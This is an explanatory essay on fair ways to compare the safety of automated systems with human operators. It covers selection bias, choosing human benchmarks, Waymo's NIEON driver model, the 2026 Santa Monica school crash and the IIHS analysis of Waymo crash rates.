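# How to compare the safety of automated systems with that of human operators

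## The comparison and how it goes wrong

Comparing the safety of an automated system with that of a human operator means finding out which does less harm at the same task. Engineers, regulators and insurers have asked this about autopilots, about devices that shut down a chemical plant when pressure rises, and more recently about driverless cars. A good answer requires measurement, but much of the public argument relies on examples, such as a crash that a machine caused or a disaster that a person averted. It is easy to choose examples that mislead in favor of either the machine or the human.

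Automation is a device or program that carries out all or part of a task that a person used to do. A thermostat is automation, as is cruise control, which controls the accelerator but leaves the steering to the driver. The operator is the person who runs or supervises the machine, vehicle or plant, such as a driver, a pilot or a control-room technician. Automation and operators often work together. Human oversight means that a person monitors an automated system and can correct or stop it, as a pilot does with the autopilot on or a shop attendant does at self-service tills.

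We can learn very little about who is safer by counting harm alone. A neighbour who scraped one bumper this year may well be a worse driver than a courier who scraped two, if the neighbour drove 2,000 miles and the courier 40,000. The miles are their exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred. For a boiler, exposure would be hours run. The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by the exposure, which is one scrape per 2,000 miles for the neighbour and one per 20,000 for the courier.

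A harm rate still treats a scrape and a fatal collision as one event each. Expected harm takes account of the difference: it is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm. Take a cook who has to remember to turn off the oven, and suppose that in a year she has a 1 in 20 chance of ruining a $40 pan and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that costs $50,000. Her expected harm is $2 + $5 = $7. An oven with an automatic timer might have a 1 in 10 chance of spoiling a $10 dinner and a 1 in 20,000 chance of the same fire, which comes to $1 + $2.50 = $3.50. The timer goes wrong about twice as often as the cook and does half the harm. (Some people would give the fire more weight than its probability warrants, and they have reasons that deserve a hearing of their own.)

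### Two operators with nothing between them

The performance of both people and machines varies. A driver may be alert one morning and drive badly another night. A machine may perform worse when its sensors are dirty, the weather changes, or a situation arises that its designers did not foresee. Each side has a best, a typical and a worst performance, so there are nine possible pairings. Comparing best with best, typical with typical or worst with worst at least matches like with like. Any other pairing favors one side regardless of the evidence.

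We can calculate the size of that lead. Suppose a human and an automatic operator are equally safe. Each shift gets a safety score, with higher scores being safer, and both operators' scores follow the same normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An observer watches 100 shifts of each, then compares the human's best shift with the machine's worst. How far apart will the two scores be on average?

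Because the two distributions are identical, the machine's expected worst score equals the human's. The expected gap between the human's best and the machine's worst is therefore the same as the expected gap between the best and worst of one operator's 100 shifts, which statisticians call the expected range. It is a standard constant in quality control, and Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* defines it for this case, a normal population with standard deviation 1. A textbook exercise posted on Stack Exchange gives values of about 3.1 standard deviations for 10 observations, 5 for 100 and 6.5 for 1,000. Readers can check this by simulation, following SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data*, by drawing 1,000 samples of 100 scores and taking the range of each.

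For 100 shifts, the machine's expected lead over its identical human counterpart looks like this, in standard deviations:

| | Human's best | Human's average | Human's worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine's best** | 0 | +2.5 | +5 |
| **Machine's average** | −2.5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| **Machine's worst** | −5 | −2.5 | 0 |

The comparison in the bottom left corner makes automation look dangerous, and the one in the top right makes it look extremely safe. Both impressions come from selecting which shifts to compare, and the error grows as more shifts are observed. If the observer compares one operator's best shift with the other's worst, the spurious gap grows from 5 after 100 shifts to 6.5 after 1,000. If he compares averages, the gap due to chance typically shrinks from about 0.14 to about 0.045 over the same period.

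Comparing the machine's worst shift with the human's best can also hide a real advantage. If the machine's whole distribution is 3 standard deviations higher than the human's, its average shift is safer than about 99.9 percent of the human's, but its worst shift in 100 will still be about 2 standard deviations below the human's best in 100. Comparing worst with worst works only if the exposures match. If the two operators are identical but we watch the machine for 1,000 shifts and the human for 100, the machine's worst shift will be about 0.75 standard deviations lower. This matters in practice because a product with thousands of copies in use accumulates shifts far faster than any one person can.

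Real harm does not follow a bell curve, because most shifts end with no harm and a few end very badly. The figures of 5 and 6.5 therefore apply only to the illustration. The direction of the error is the same for any shared distribution, since the expected best is never below the expected worst, and more observation cannot narrow the gap between them.

### Rescues, stoppages and a warship

Computer professionals were complaining about lopsided comparisons by the late 1980s. Some did so in the RISKS Forum, an electronic digest on the dangers of computer systems that Peter G. Neumann moderated for a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery. In August 1989 the RISKS Digest (1989) reprinted a *New York Times* article by Carl Levin about the fear that automated jets would erode pilots' skills. Aviation experts in the article cited two United Airlines crews. One had crash-landed a DC-10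 at Sioux City, Iowa, after a disintegrating engine crippled the hydraulics, and 185 of the 296 people aboard survived. The other had landed a Boeing 747 in Honolulu after it lost a cargo door, a large piece of fuselage and the use of two engines, saving everyone aboard except the nine passengers killed in the accident.

Brinton Cooper, a regular contributor to the *RISKS-FORUM Digest*, objected in the issue of 23 August 1989 that the article listed emergencies in which a pilot's skill had saved lives, but none in which automation had coped with conditions too complex and too fast for any human. He was nearly right, though Levin did give the machines some credit. United's head of pilot training told him that the airline had flown Boeing 767s since 1982 and that he knew of no deviation of more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. That seven-year record was less striking than the two captains'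 stories in the same article. This imbalance can arise without any prejudice in the reporter, because a pilot saving a crippled aircraft is a newsworthy event, while a flight on which automation keeps an emergency from developing looks like any other.

Balancing cases do turn up when somebody looks for them. RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, collected several, among them the US Navy's decision to speed up its purchase of digital flight controls for the F-14 fighter in order to reduce loss-of-control accidents. (A purchase made in the hope of fewer accidents is weaker evidence than a count of them.)

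Cooper had come close to the same mistake in the previous issue. He had wondered whether computers failed less often in medicine than in banking or transport, because the digest carried fewer horror stories about hospitals, though he admitted that he had not sampled the subject scientifically. Which stories the digest carried depended on who wrote in. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, replied that the US Food and Drug Administration's database held large numbers of computer errors and recalls, and that medicine had proportionally as many faults as other fields, given the complexity of the systems and how much they were used.

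Pete Lucas, writing in the August 1989 issue that carried Cooper's objection, called the human brain the best real-time guidance system available "if it is working properly". That condition excludes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers from the human record, and Lucas made no similar allowance for machines. He did grant, in the same message, that human drivers were killing people at an unacceptable level.

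That week a computer failure also stopped trading on the Toronto Stock Exchange for almost three hours, and an angry trader demanded to know who was accountable. Writing in the RISKS Digest, Rich D'Ippolito cited the exchange's statement that its primary and backup systems had never failed together in 26 years, calculated an availability of 99.9986 percent, and asked how much the traders had made with the chalkboard system. He seems to have counted nights and weekends. If we count only trading hours, assuming six hours a day and 250 days a year, availability would be nearer 99.992 percent, and any smaller stoppages would lower it further. Still, unlike the trader, he considered how long the system had been running and what the alternative was.

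Steven Philipson took up the point about alternatives a year later, in a dispute over the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Clifford Johnson had argued that officers with a few minutes to decide can only gamble that their computers are right. Philipson replied in the RISKS Digest (1990) that drivers gamble on their speedometers every day, and that this is sensible because a speedometer is usually close to correct. "A computer system does not have to be perfect to be useful," he wrote, even in critical applications. He added that crews had fired on friendly and harmless craft when no computer was present, and that removing computers would not end such mistakes.

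This rules out perfection as the test, but it leaves open whether the computer is an improvement. People made similar mistakes without computers, but to show which arrangement is safer Philipson would have needed the rate of harm with and without them, and he gave neither. The *Vincennes* disaster is also hard to classify as a human or a computer failure, because by his account the inquiry faulted one officer for misreading the altitude and speed, another for not checking, and the display for making a misreading more likely.

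Road safety officials have since taken up the complaint. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state highway safety offices in the United States. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), a statement of 23 July, he said that the public had expected autonomous vehicles to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" of more than 36,000 deaths a year. He wanted the vehicles judged on data from millions of miles, not on a single viral video. The death count alone cannot show that machines would do better, because it doesn't account for how many miles people drove. Adkins's case rests on the insurance institute study he was welcoming, which found that driverless cars from one company, Waymo, had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities.

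### The opposite error

Enthusiasts for automation can cheat by comparing the machine's best performance, such as a smooth demonstration on a dry, well-marked highway, with that of a drunk driver. Peter Hancock of the University of Central Florida, who studies how people work with machines, called most comparisons up to then uneven at best and unfair at worst in *Are autonomous cars really safer than human drivers?* (2018), an essay reprinted by Scientific American. He granted that self-driving cars do not get tired, angry, frustrated or drunk, but thought they could not yet handle uncertain and ambiguous situations as skilfully as an attentive driver. A fair comparison should therefore include attentive drivers as well as drunk ones.

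Driving conditions also differed. Human crash statistics include driving in heavy rain, on dirt tracks and on steep, snowy slopes. Much of the data on self-driving cars came from western states, often in good weather. A large part of it came from one-way, multi-lane highways, where a driver mostly has to stay in lane and keep back from the car ahead. Hancock observed that machines were good at this, but that people are too. His description of the data is now dated, since driverless cars carry passengers through city traffic, but his objection applies to any machine whose record comes from easier conditions than the human one.

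A subtler version of the error uses no demonstration, only the claim that driver error accounts for more than 90 percent of crashes. Popular Science recounts that Elaine Chao, as US Secretary of Transportation, put the figure at 94 percent when she introduced federal rules to encourage driverless cars. According to Vice, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, used the same figure on its website to explain the potential of automated vehicles. The listener is meant to conclude that a car without a driver would avoid about nine crashes in ten.

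The 94 percent figure comes from a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, in which the agency's investigators assigned each crash a "critical reason". Autocar reports that this meant the last event in the causal chain. The agency warned that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", as quoted in Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020). Older figures have similar problems. Stanford CIS (2013), a law school centre on technology, lists a 1980 British study that reached 95 percent by counting pedestrians' errors and impairment along with drivers' errors, and a 2001 American study that reached 99 percent by counting any driver error that "caused or contributed to" the crash. David Shinar, who worked on another early study, said that people cite it for the wrong reason. Visual Expert quotes him as saying that it identified behaviour that, if changed,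 would have prevented the accident. By that test, a crash on an icy bend counts as driver error if driving more slowly would have prevented it, even if gritting the road would have too. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, called the 94 percent figure misleading and wanted the Department of Transportation to drop it, according to Automotive Fleet's *Nation's Top Safety Investigator Calls Out DOT for Misleading Crash Stat* (2022).

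Hancock's objection would hold even if nobody disputed the percentage. He accepted that most crashes involve some driver error, but argued that the percentage doesn't show how often drivers crash, because it leaves out all the crashes they avoid. He asked whether drivers have one collision per billion chances to crash or one per trillion. Where people do nearly all the driving, they will make nearly all the driving errors, however good they are.

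Eliminating human error can still leave roads more dangerous if the machine fails where drivers would have succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers on a road network face a million moments a year when a wrong move would cause a crash, and that ten crashes follow, nine of them through driver error. A machine replaces the drivers and makes none of those nine errors, but it mishandles one in 50,000 of the moments that drivers used to handle safely. That adds 20 crashes, so the yearly total rises from 10 to 21.

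To rule this out, we would need to know how often each kind of driver meets such a moment and gets through it safely, which Hancock conceded is extremely hard to find out. He compared it to estimating how many people you did not bump into in the hallway today. The answer depends on how crowded the hallway was and how long you walked there, and people immediately forget such non-events, if they notice them at all. The usual substitute is miles driven, which is a rough measure because a mile of empty highway has far fewer chances to crash than a mile of city street.

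## Which human performance sets the standard

Even if we could count the chances to crash perfectly, the comparison would still depend on which human drivers we chose. An automated system may be safer than a teenager who is reading a text message but more dangerous than a taxi driver with thirty years' experience. Writers on automated driving use four human standards, each suited to a different question, and often don't say which one they are using.

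The population average is the harm rate of everyone who does the task, including people who are drunk or having a bad night. A machine with a lower rate would reduce harm if it took over the same share of everyone's driving. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the insurance institute study of Waymo's cars that Adkins welcomed, used this standard. Changing Lanes' newsletter essay *Better Than Whom?* (2026) makes a good case for it, although its author wants a stricter one. The essay argues that every kilometre a safer-than-average machine does not drive is left to a human who may be impaired, distracted or exhausted.

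Others think the average driver is far too low a standard. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) instead compares cars of any kind with public transport, and cites Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, who reported that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. If a robotaxi's passengers would otherwise have taken the bus, the human to compare it with is a bus driver.

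Comparing a machine with the operator it replaces shows whether that particular substitution improves safety. The result can differ sharply from a comparison with the average operator. Suppose 100 people each drive the same distance. Ninety of them have 1 crash per million miles and ten have 11, so the average is 2. A machine has 1.5. If it replaces all 100 drivers, crashes fall by a quarter. If it replaces only the ten dangerous drivers, the overall rate falls to 1.05. But if it replaces only the ninety safe drivers, the rate rises to 2.45, even though the machine is safer than the average driver.

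The competent and careful operator is sober and attentive, keeps to the rules, and slows down when a scene looks risky. A machine meets this standard if it drives as well as we are entitled to expect of anyone on the road. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, defends this standard. He argues that avoiding crashes takes more than reacting quickly. He said in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones, but old drivers have much better safety records. He also doubts that statistics will persuade the public, because after each crash people ask whether a human would have avoided it.

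The best operator is the highest standard, and mainly interests designers who want to know how much more safety they could gain. Builders of expert systems, for instance, have tried to copy the best operator in a plant. Requiring a machine to match the best operator before it is allowed to work at all could exclude one that is safer than nearly everybody now doing the job.

### What the law requires

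Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of these standards. Section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the Secretary of State to prepare principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". They must also aim to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without the vehicles (39 Essex Chambers, *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*).

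A machine can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The machine in the example above would improve road safety if everybody switched to it, yet it crashes 50% more often than the ninety careful drivers. Even a machine as safe as those ninety could increase casualties if its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus.

The wording does not specify how to measure a careful and competent driver. In the summer of 2025 ministers asked for evidence on how to describe the standard and measure performance against it, according to the UK Government's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles*. By June 2026 they had a draft statement out for consultation. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as a guide for the Secretary of State when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. The government plans the secondary legislation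 for the second half of 2027, according to the UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and brakes for itself on the highway, requires the system to keep risks at least as low as a competent and careful human driver could. To help apply this standard, it provides two computer models of such a driver, which help sort dangerous situations into preventable and unpreventable ones. One model uses fixed thresholds, such as the time left before a collision.

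An engineer can test a car against a model of a human driver before the car goes on sale, which is a great advantage over arguing afterwards about whether it drove carefully. But the model may react more slowly than the drivers it represents. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a paper on how road users time their actions, reports that a reference model with a fixed reaction time began braking later than human drivers did in real near misses. A car that only matched that model would be less safe than people would expect from the standard's name.

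### A driver who never looks away

Waymo has built a model of a human driver, called NIEON, that has no fixed reaction time. The name stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict, meaning a situation that will end in a collision unless someone takes urgent action. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) explains how the model works and gives the results of running it on real crashes. Waymo employees wrote the study, which the company first released in 2022.

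The model begins with the moment at which the driver reacts. In a laboratory, the clock starts when a light comes on, but in traffic there is often no clear starting point, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out. NIEON therefore treats a reaction as a change of belief. A driver expects the car ahead to keep moving, sees evidence that it is stopping, and acts once enough of that evidence has built up. Analysts mark when the surprising evidence starts and when it ends, and the interval between the two is the ramp-up time. The response time then follows from a straight line:

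response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

Waymo fits such lines to real crashes and near misses in which the drivers had their eyes on the road. The modelled driver responds quickly when a child darts out, because the ramp-up is short, and more slowly when a car drifts gradually into the lane. Waymo can also make the modelled driver faster or slower by changing the constant *a*, which is much like choosing a different percentile of human drivers, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022).

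The modelled driver then takes evasive action. Braking builds up at 30 metres per second cubed to a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared, which takes just over a quarter of a second. To swerve, the driver steers toward a point 4 metres to one side and some way ahead, within limits on sideways acceleration taken from human near misses. The simulation tests straight-line braking, braking with a swerve to the left, and braking with a swerve to the right. It discards any swerve that leaves the road or hits something fixed, such as a raised curb.

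Scanlon and colleagues used crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo already ran a driverless taxi service. They requested the records of all 107 fatal collisions there from 2008 to 2017, and an outside engineering firm, which did not know who would use the results, reconstructed 91 of them. The researchers then excluded vehicles and roads unsuited to Waymo's cars, such as roads with limits above 45 mph. That left 72 crashes in which they could replace a total of 91 drivers, one at a time, with Waymo's software. Of these drivers, 52 had made the surprising move that led to the crash, and 39 had faced such a move by another road user.

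The software avoided all 52 crashes in the first group because it never ran the red light or made the other moves that had started them. In the second group, the car was hit from behind in three cases regardless of what the software did, and in 20 cases the software avoided the collision without any emergency maneuver. The other 16 cases needed hard braking or a swerve, and the team ran NIEON on these. Waymo's software avoided 12 of the 16 collisions, and the modelled human avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, the software cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 percent and the model cut it by 84 percent.

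A difference of two collisions is small. If the software and the model were equally good and chance decided each case where their outcomes differed, the software would do better in both cases a quarter of the time. The injury estimates are more consistent, since the software had the lower risk in all six cases where the model failed to avoid a collision. The simulation also put the software at a disadvantage by assuming unusually long processing delays in every component at once. However, every case came from a fatal crash involving human drivers, so the sample leaves out situations that people handle safely and a machine might not.

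NIEON is a demanding standard because no real person is always attentive. Scanlon and colleagues note that even somebody who always reacted with average speed would probably crash far less than the average driver, whose performance varies with distraction and drink. But the model is also lenient, because it starts from the speed and position that Waymo's car had when the conflict began. This ensures that any difference in outcome comes from the reaction, but it also means the comparison cannot detect whether Waymo's car arrived too fast. In one of the 16 cases, the original driver had been traveling just below the speed limit. NIEON started at Waymo's speed, which was the limit, and its estimated injury risk was higher than in the original fatal crash.

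### Seventeen miles an hour near a school

A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 turned this question into a public dispute. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report of 3 March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and, now empty, turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the curb, and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance.

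Waymo presented the outcome as a success in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company said its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Citing its own peer-reviewed model, it said a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the figures are right, the gap is serious, since a car at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph.

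Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objected that Waymo's reasoning, like NIEON, begins too late, when the child becomes visible. A careful driver would already have slowed on seeing a school at drop-off time, when, he wrote, it is ordinary for a child to step out from between vehicles. He considers such models useful but insufficient for judging whether a driver was negligent. He acknowledged that he did not know whether the car had adapted its speed to the scene, and he gave Waymo no credit for anything it had not claimed.

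Some arithmetic on Waymo's own figures supports his case. At a steady rate of braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. That difference is 17² − 6² = 253 for slowing from 17 mph to 6, and 16² = 256 for stopping from 16 mph. A car that began braking at the same spot from just under 16 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching the child. The attentive human in Waymo's comparison seems to have braked about a quarter of a second later than the machine, assuming that both braked as hard as NIEON does. That person would have stopped in time from about 12 mph. This calculation simplifies the event, because a slower car would also have reached the spot later. But approaching about 5 mph slower would have protected the child at least as much as the machine's faster reaction did.

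The speed limits don't show whether 17 mph was careful. According to the NTSB, the crash happened in a school zone with a 25-mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* inferred that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the car had just turned, and with ordinary acceleration it could have left the slower zone at 15 mph and reached 17 before it braked.

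The board has not determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account gives no impact speed, so it supports neither Waymo's figure of 6 mph nor the 14 mph given for a hypothetical human driver. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, is investigating separately. In its *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and asked whether the car had used appropriate caution in those conditions. The girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the guard, according to the police account in Santa Monica Daily Press' *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle*. Where she crossed is relevant to who was at fault, but much less to whether a careful driver would have expected that a child might do this.

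The careful driver's standard also applies to conduct that has injured nobody. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the same agency opened a query on 9 November 2026 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles for passing stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car started moving again while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had greatly improved its cars' behavior and had received no citations since March. None of these 19 violations would count toward a crash rate, but any driving examiner would fail a person for one of them.

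There are good arguments against making carefulness the test. Changing Lanes points out that a machine needs its instructions in advance, and that if people define reasonable caution only after a crash, every crash will prove that the car should have been more cautious. Companies might then keep their cars out of difficult places and run them on wide, empty roads after midnight. The author takes both dangers seriously but thinks that neither excuses the Santa Monica crash, where any experienced driver would have recognised the warning signs. He proposes fixed rules for obvious hazards such as school zones. For other situations, companies would disclose what the car perceived and how it responded, and regulators would say beforehand that a bad outcome does not by itself imply fault.

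The harder objection is that a stricter standard could delay release. Scanlon and colleagues cite Kalra and Groves (2017), who found that releasing a hypothetical system slightly safer than human drivers would do more good overall than waiting for a much safer one. Changing Lanes replies that a careful machine would replace drunk drivers too. That is true once the machine exists, but it does not help the people who die while its makers are still developing it. How much this matters depends on how long the extra care takes to build, and making a car drive a few miles an hour slower past a school at drop-off time should not take long.

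### Safer than me

The public may want more safety than any of these experts do. Nees (2019) found that most people rate their own driving as above average, so the promise of a car safer than the average driver means little to them. Rafe and Das (2026) review this research in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* and conclude that the self-rating sets a benchmark no automated system can credibly meet. In a 2020 experiment, Liu and colleagues found that people wanted automated cars to be substantially safer than human drivers before accepting them. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) traced this demand to distrust of algorithms, greater moral outrage when a machine causes the harm, and a preference for human control even when the outcomes are the same.

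People's ratings of their own driving raise the standard they set for a machine. Someone who believes she has 1 crash per million miles will refuse a machine that has 1.5, even though the human average is 2. She may be right about her own driving. In the example of the 100 drivers, ninety are safer than average because a few very bad drivers pull the average up, so a majority can be right to call themselves better than average. For those ninety, refusing the machine is sensible. But the other ten probably think they are safer than average too, and their refusal leads to avoidable deaths.

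People apply a different standard to others than to themselves. Agarwal and De Freitas (2024, also described by Rafe and Das) found that consumers want less automation for themselves than for other people because they have an inflated view of their own driving, not because they view the machines differently. People are more critical of other drivers. In a 2024 Pew survey, 49 percent of Americans said that people in their area were driving less safely than five years before. Pedestrians and cyclists, who are at risk from other people's driving, viewed automated cars more favorably than regular drivers did in a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues. For a pedestrian, the relevant human is whoever is driving nearby, so the standard is close to the population average.

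The demand for a much safer machine can still be justified. Some reasons for it, such as anger at harm done by a machine, concern how much a failure should count. But a person who demands it because she drives well is making the factual assumption that the machine would replace a driver as good as she is.

### Who would have been on duty

When the aim is to reduce harm, the standard to use also depends on whether the best operator would in fact be on duty. Suppose a port runs a crane for all 168 hours of the week. The best operator works 40 of those hours and averages 1 dropped load per 1,000 hours across all her shifts. Her colleagues cover the remaining 128 hours and average 4, so the rate for the whole roster is about 3.3. An automatic crane with a rate of 2 would drop loads twice as often as the best operator, but if it replaced the whole roster, it would cut the number of dropped loads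 by almost 40 percent. The port could do even better by keeping her on her own shifts and using the automatic crane for the rest, which would bring the rate down to about 1.8.

The right human standard for an automated vehicle depends on where and when it drives. When a bar closes, the people about to drive often don't include a careful and competent driver, so an automated vehicle that falls short of that standard may still save lives. Many of the drivers outside a school in the morning are parents who know the street and expect children to run into it. The careful driver is a realistic alternative there, so a vehicle that is only safer than the average driver could make the street more dangerous.

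The standard of care still matters where no careful driver would have been available. We do not excuse a drunk driver just because someone drunker would otherwise have driven. A company is likewise responsible for the speed it chooses for its cars past a school, and it has less excuse than a parent running late, because it makes the choice in advance, without time pressure, for every car in the fleet.

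## Measuring crash rates fairly: driverless cars and human drivers

Teoh and colleagues, working for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), concluded that Waymo's driverless cars crash 68 percent less often than human drivers, even though the crash records they compiled show a rate 83 percent higher for Waymo. Between July 2021 and December 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, and a federal database recorded 372 of their crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. Police records show 4.1 crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same metropolitan areas.

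The contradiction arises because the two lists use different rules for including a crash. Companies running driverless cars had to report almost any physical contact to the federal road safety agency, while a human driver's scrape enters a police database only if someone thinks it is worth reporting. Waymo estimates that 41 percent of the collisions it reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

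A fair comparison has to count the same kind of crash for driverless cars and human drivers, above the same reporting threshold. It has to divide each count by a known number of miles driven, and the human miles should come from similar roads in the same years. Scrapes and serious injuries need separate rates, because a large fall in scrapes could hide a rise in injuries in a combined rate. Readers also need to know who supplied each number, because many come from the company whose cars are being evaluated.

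Most of these requirements appear in the 2025 RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on what safety data can establish, explains that under the checklist, researchers should align crash outcomes with exposure and account for geography, road type and operating conditions. The paper adds that more data helps only if it reduces uncertainty about whether the observations support the claim. Teoh and Kidd of the institute and several Waymo researchers are among the checklist's fifteen authors, and they also produced the main studies that follow it.

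### Which crashes count

A crash rate can count either crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Official summaries often give the first kind of rate, while a company's record of its own fleet gives the second. Waymo, which uses this example, puts the American figures for 2022 at 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's record with the lower figure would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is. Teoh and colleagues avoided this by counting each vehicle involved in a crash separately on both sides of the comparison.

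The researchers started with 1,692 federal records. Many were duplicates, because companies file updates and because two firms may each have to report the same crash. General Motors, for instance, duplicated the reports of Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened with a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They also dropped two that had no usable description, which left 736.

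The reporting threshold was harder to deal with. The damage that makes a crash reportable was $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona, but many drivers don't report crashes that meet the threshold. More than half of American crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries, were not reported to the police. Researchers can add an estimate of the missing crashes to the human count, or compare only crashes so serious that few go unreported. Teoh and colleagues instead removed incidents from the driverless cars' count. They read the narrative of every incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors and no well-known name on its side.

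A light tap can break a sensor, so the repair bill is a poor guide to how hard the impact was. An airbag deployment always made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from somebody who then left the scene did not. Two of the three authors had to agree on each case, and all three discussed any that remained unresolved. They judged 80 of the 736 crashes reportable and another 79 possibly reportable, and they counted both groups, for a total of 159 crashes, or 22 percent. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these.

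The authors admit that this coding is subjective, but only a large error would erase Waymo's advantage. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 police-reported crashes in 50 million miles. For them to be no safer than human drivers, the coders would have had to miss more than two-thirds of the reportable crashes among the 372. If the coders had counted only the 25 they felt sure about, Waymo's crash rate would have been 88 percent lower than the human rate.

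One of their checks is less reassuring than they suggest. According to the federal records, police were involved in 68 percent of the crashes they coded as reportable, 42 percent of the possibly reportable ones and 16 percent of the rest. They infer that, if anything, they counted too many crashes. But the last group contains 577 crashes, so 16 percent is about 92, more than the 87 or so with police involvement among the crashes they counted. In total, police were involved in about 180 crashes, compared with the 159 in the count. This comparison is rough, since an officer may look into a crash without filing a report. If we scale up Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion, its advantage falls from 68 percent to about 64 percent.

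### Crashes per million miles

The 64 crashes happened over 49.96 million miles. Human drivers had 901,525 involvements over 221,992 million miles, so the two rates are:

Waymo: 64 ÷ 49.96 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

Human drivers: 901,525 ÷ 221,992 = 4.06 crashes per million miles

Dividing 1.28 by 4.06 gives 0.32, or 68 percent fewer crashes per mile. Because 64 is a small number, the ratio could be too high or too low by chance. Teoh and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, or 60 to 75 percent fewer crashes.

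The result applies only to Waymo because no other company published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 reportable or possibly reportable crashes in the same data, but without their mileage we can't tell whether that is many or few. A company with a poor record has little reason to volunteer its mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said the current data were not adequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion.

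The mileage figure also comes from Waymo. An error in it would have to be very large to matter, because 64 crashes would match the human rate only if the cars had driven fewer than 16 million miles.

The advantage varied a good deal between cities:

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
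| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

In Austin the advantage vanished, but the figure depends on two crashes. One fewer would have put Waymo 48 percent below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55 percent above. (The institute's press release gives the difference as 4 percent, apparently because it worked from unrounded rates.)

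In San Francisco, Waymo had 25 crashes where the human rate predicts 38, a real but modest improvement. The human benchmark may partly explain why the advantage is smaller there. Waymo drove roughly within San Francisco itself, while the human figures cover an urban area that includes Oakland and other neighboring places, where driving may be easier. The government's estimate of miles driven in that area also rose 29 percent in 2024, though the number of crashes fell slightly. The authors suspected a data error or a change in state reporting, but they used the figures anyway and found that their overall conclusions held up. If the 2024 mileage had stayed at its 2023 level, the advantage in San Francisco would have been larger, at about 41 percent.

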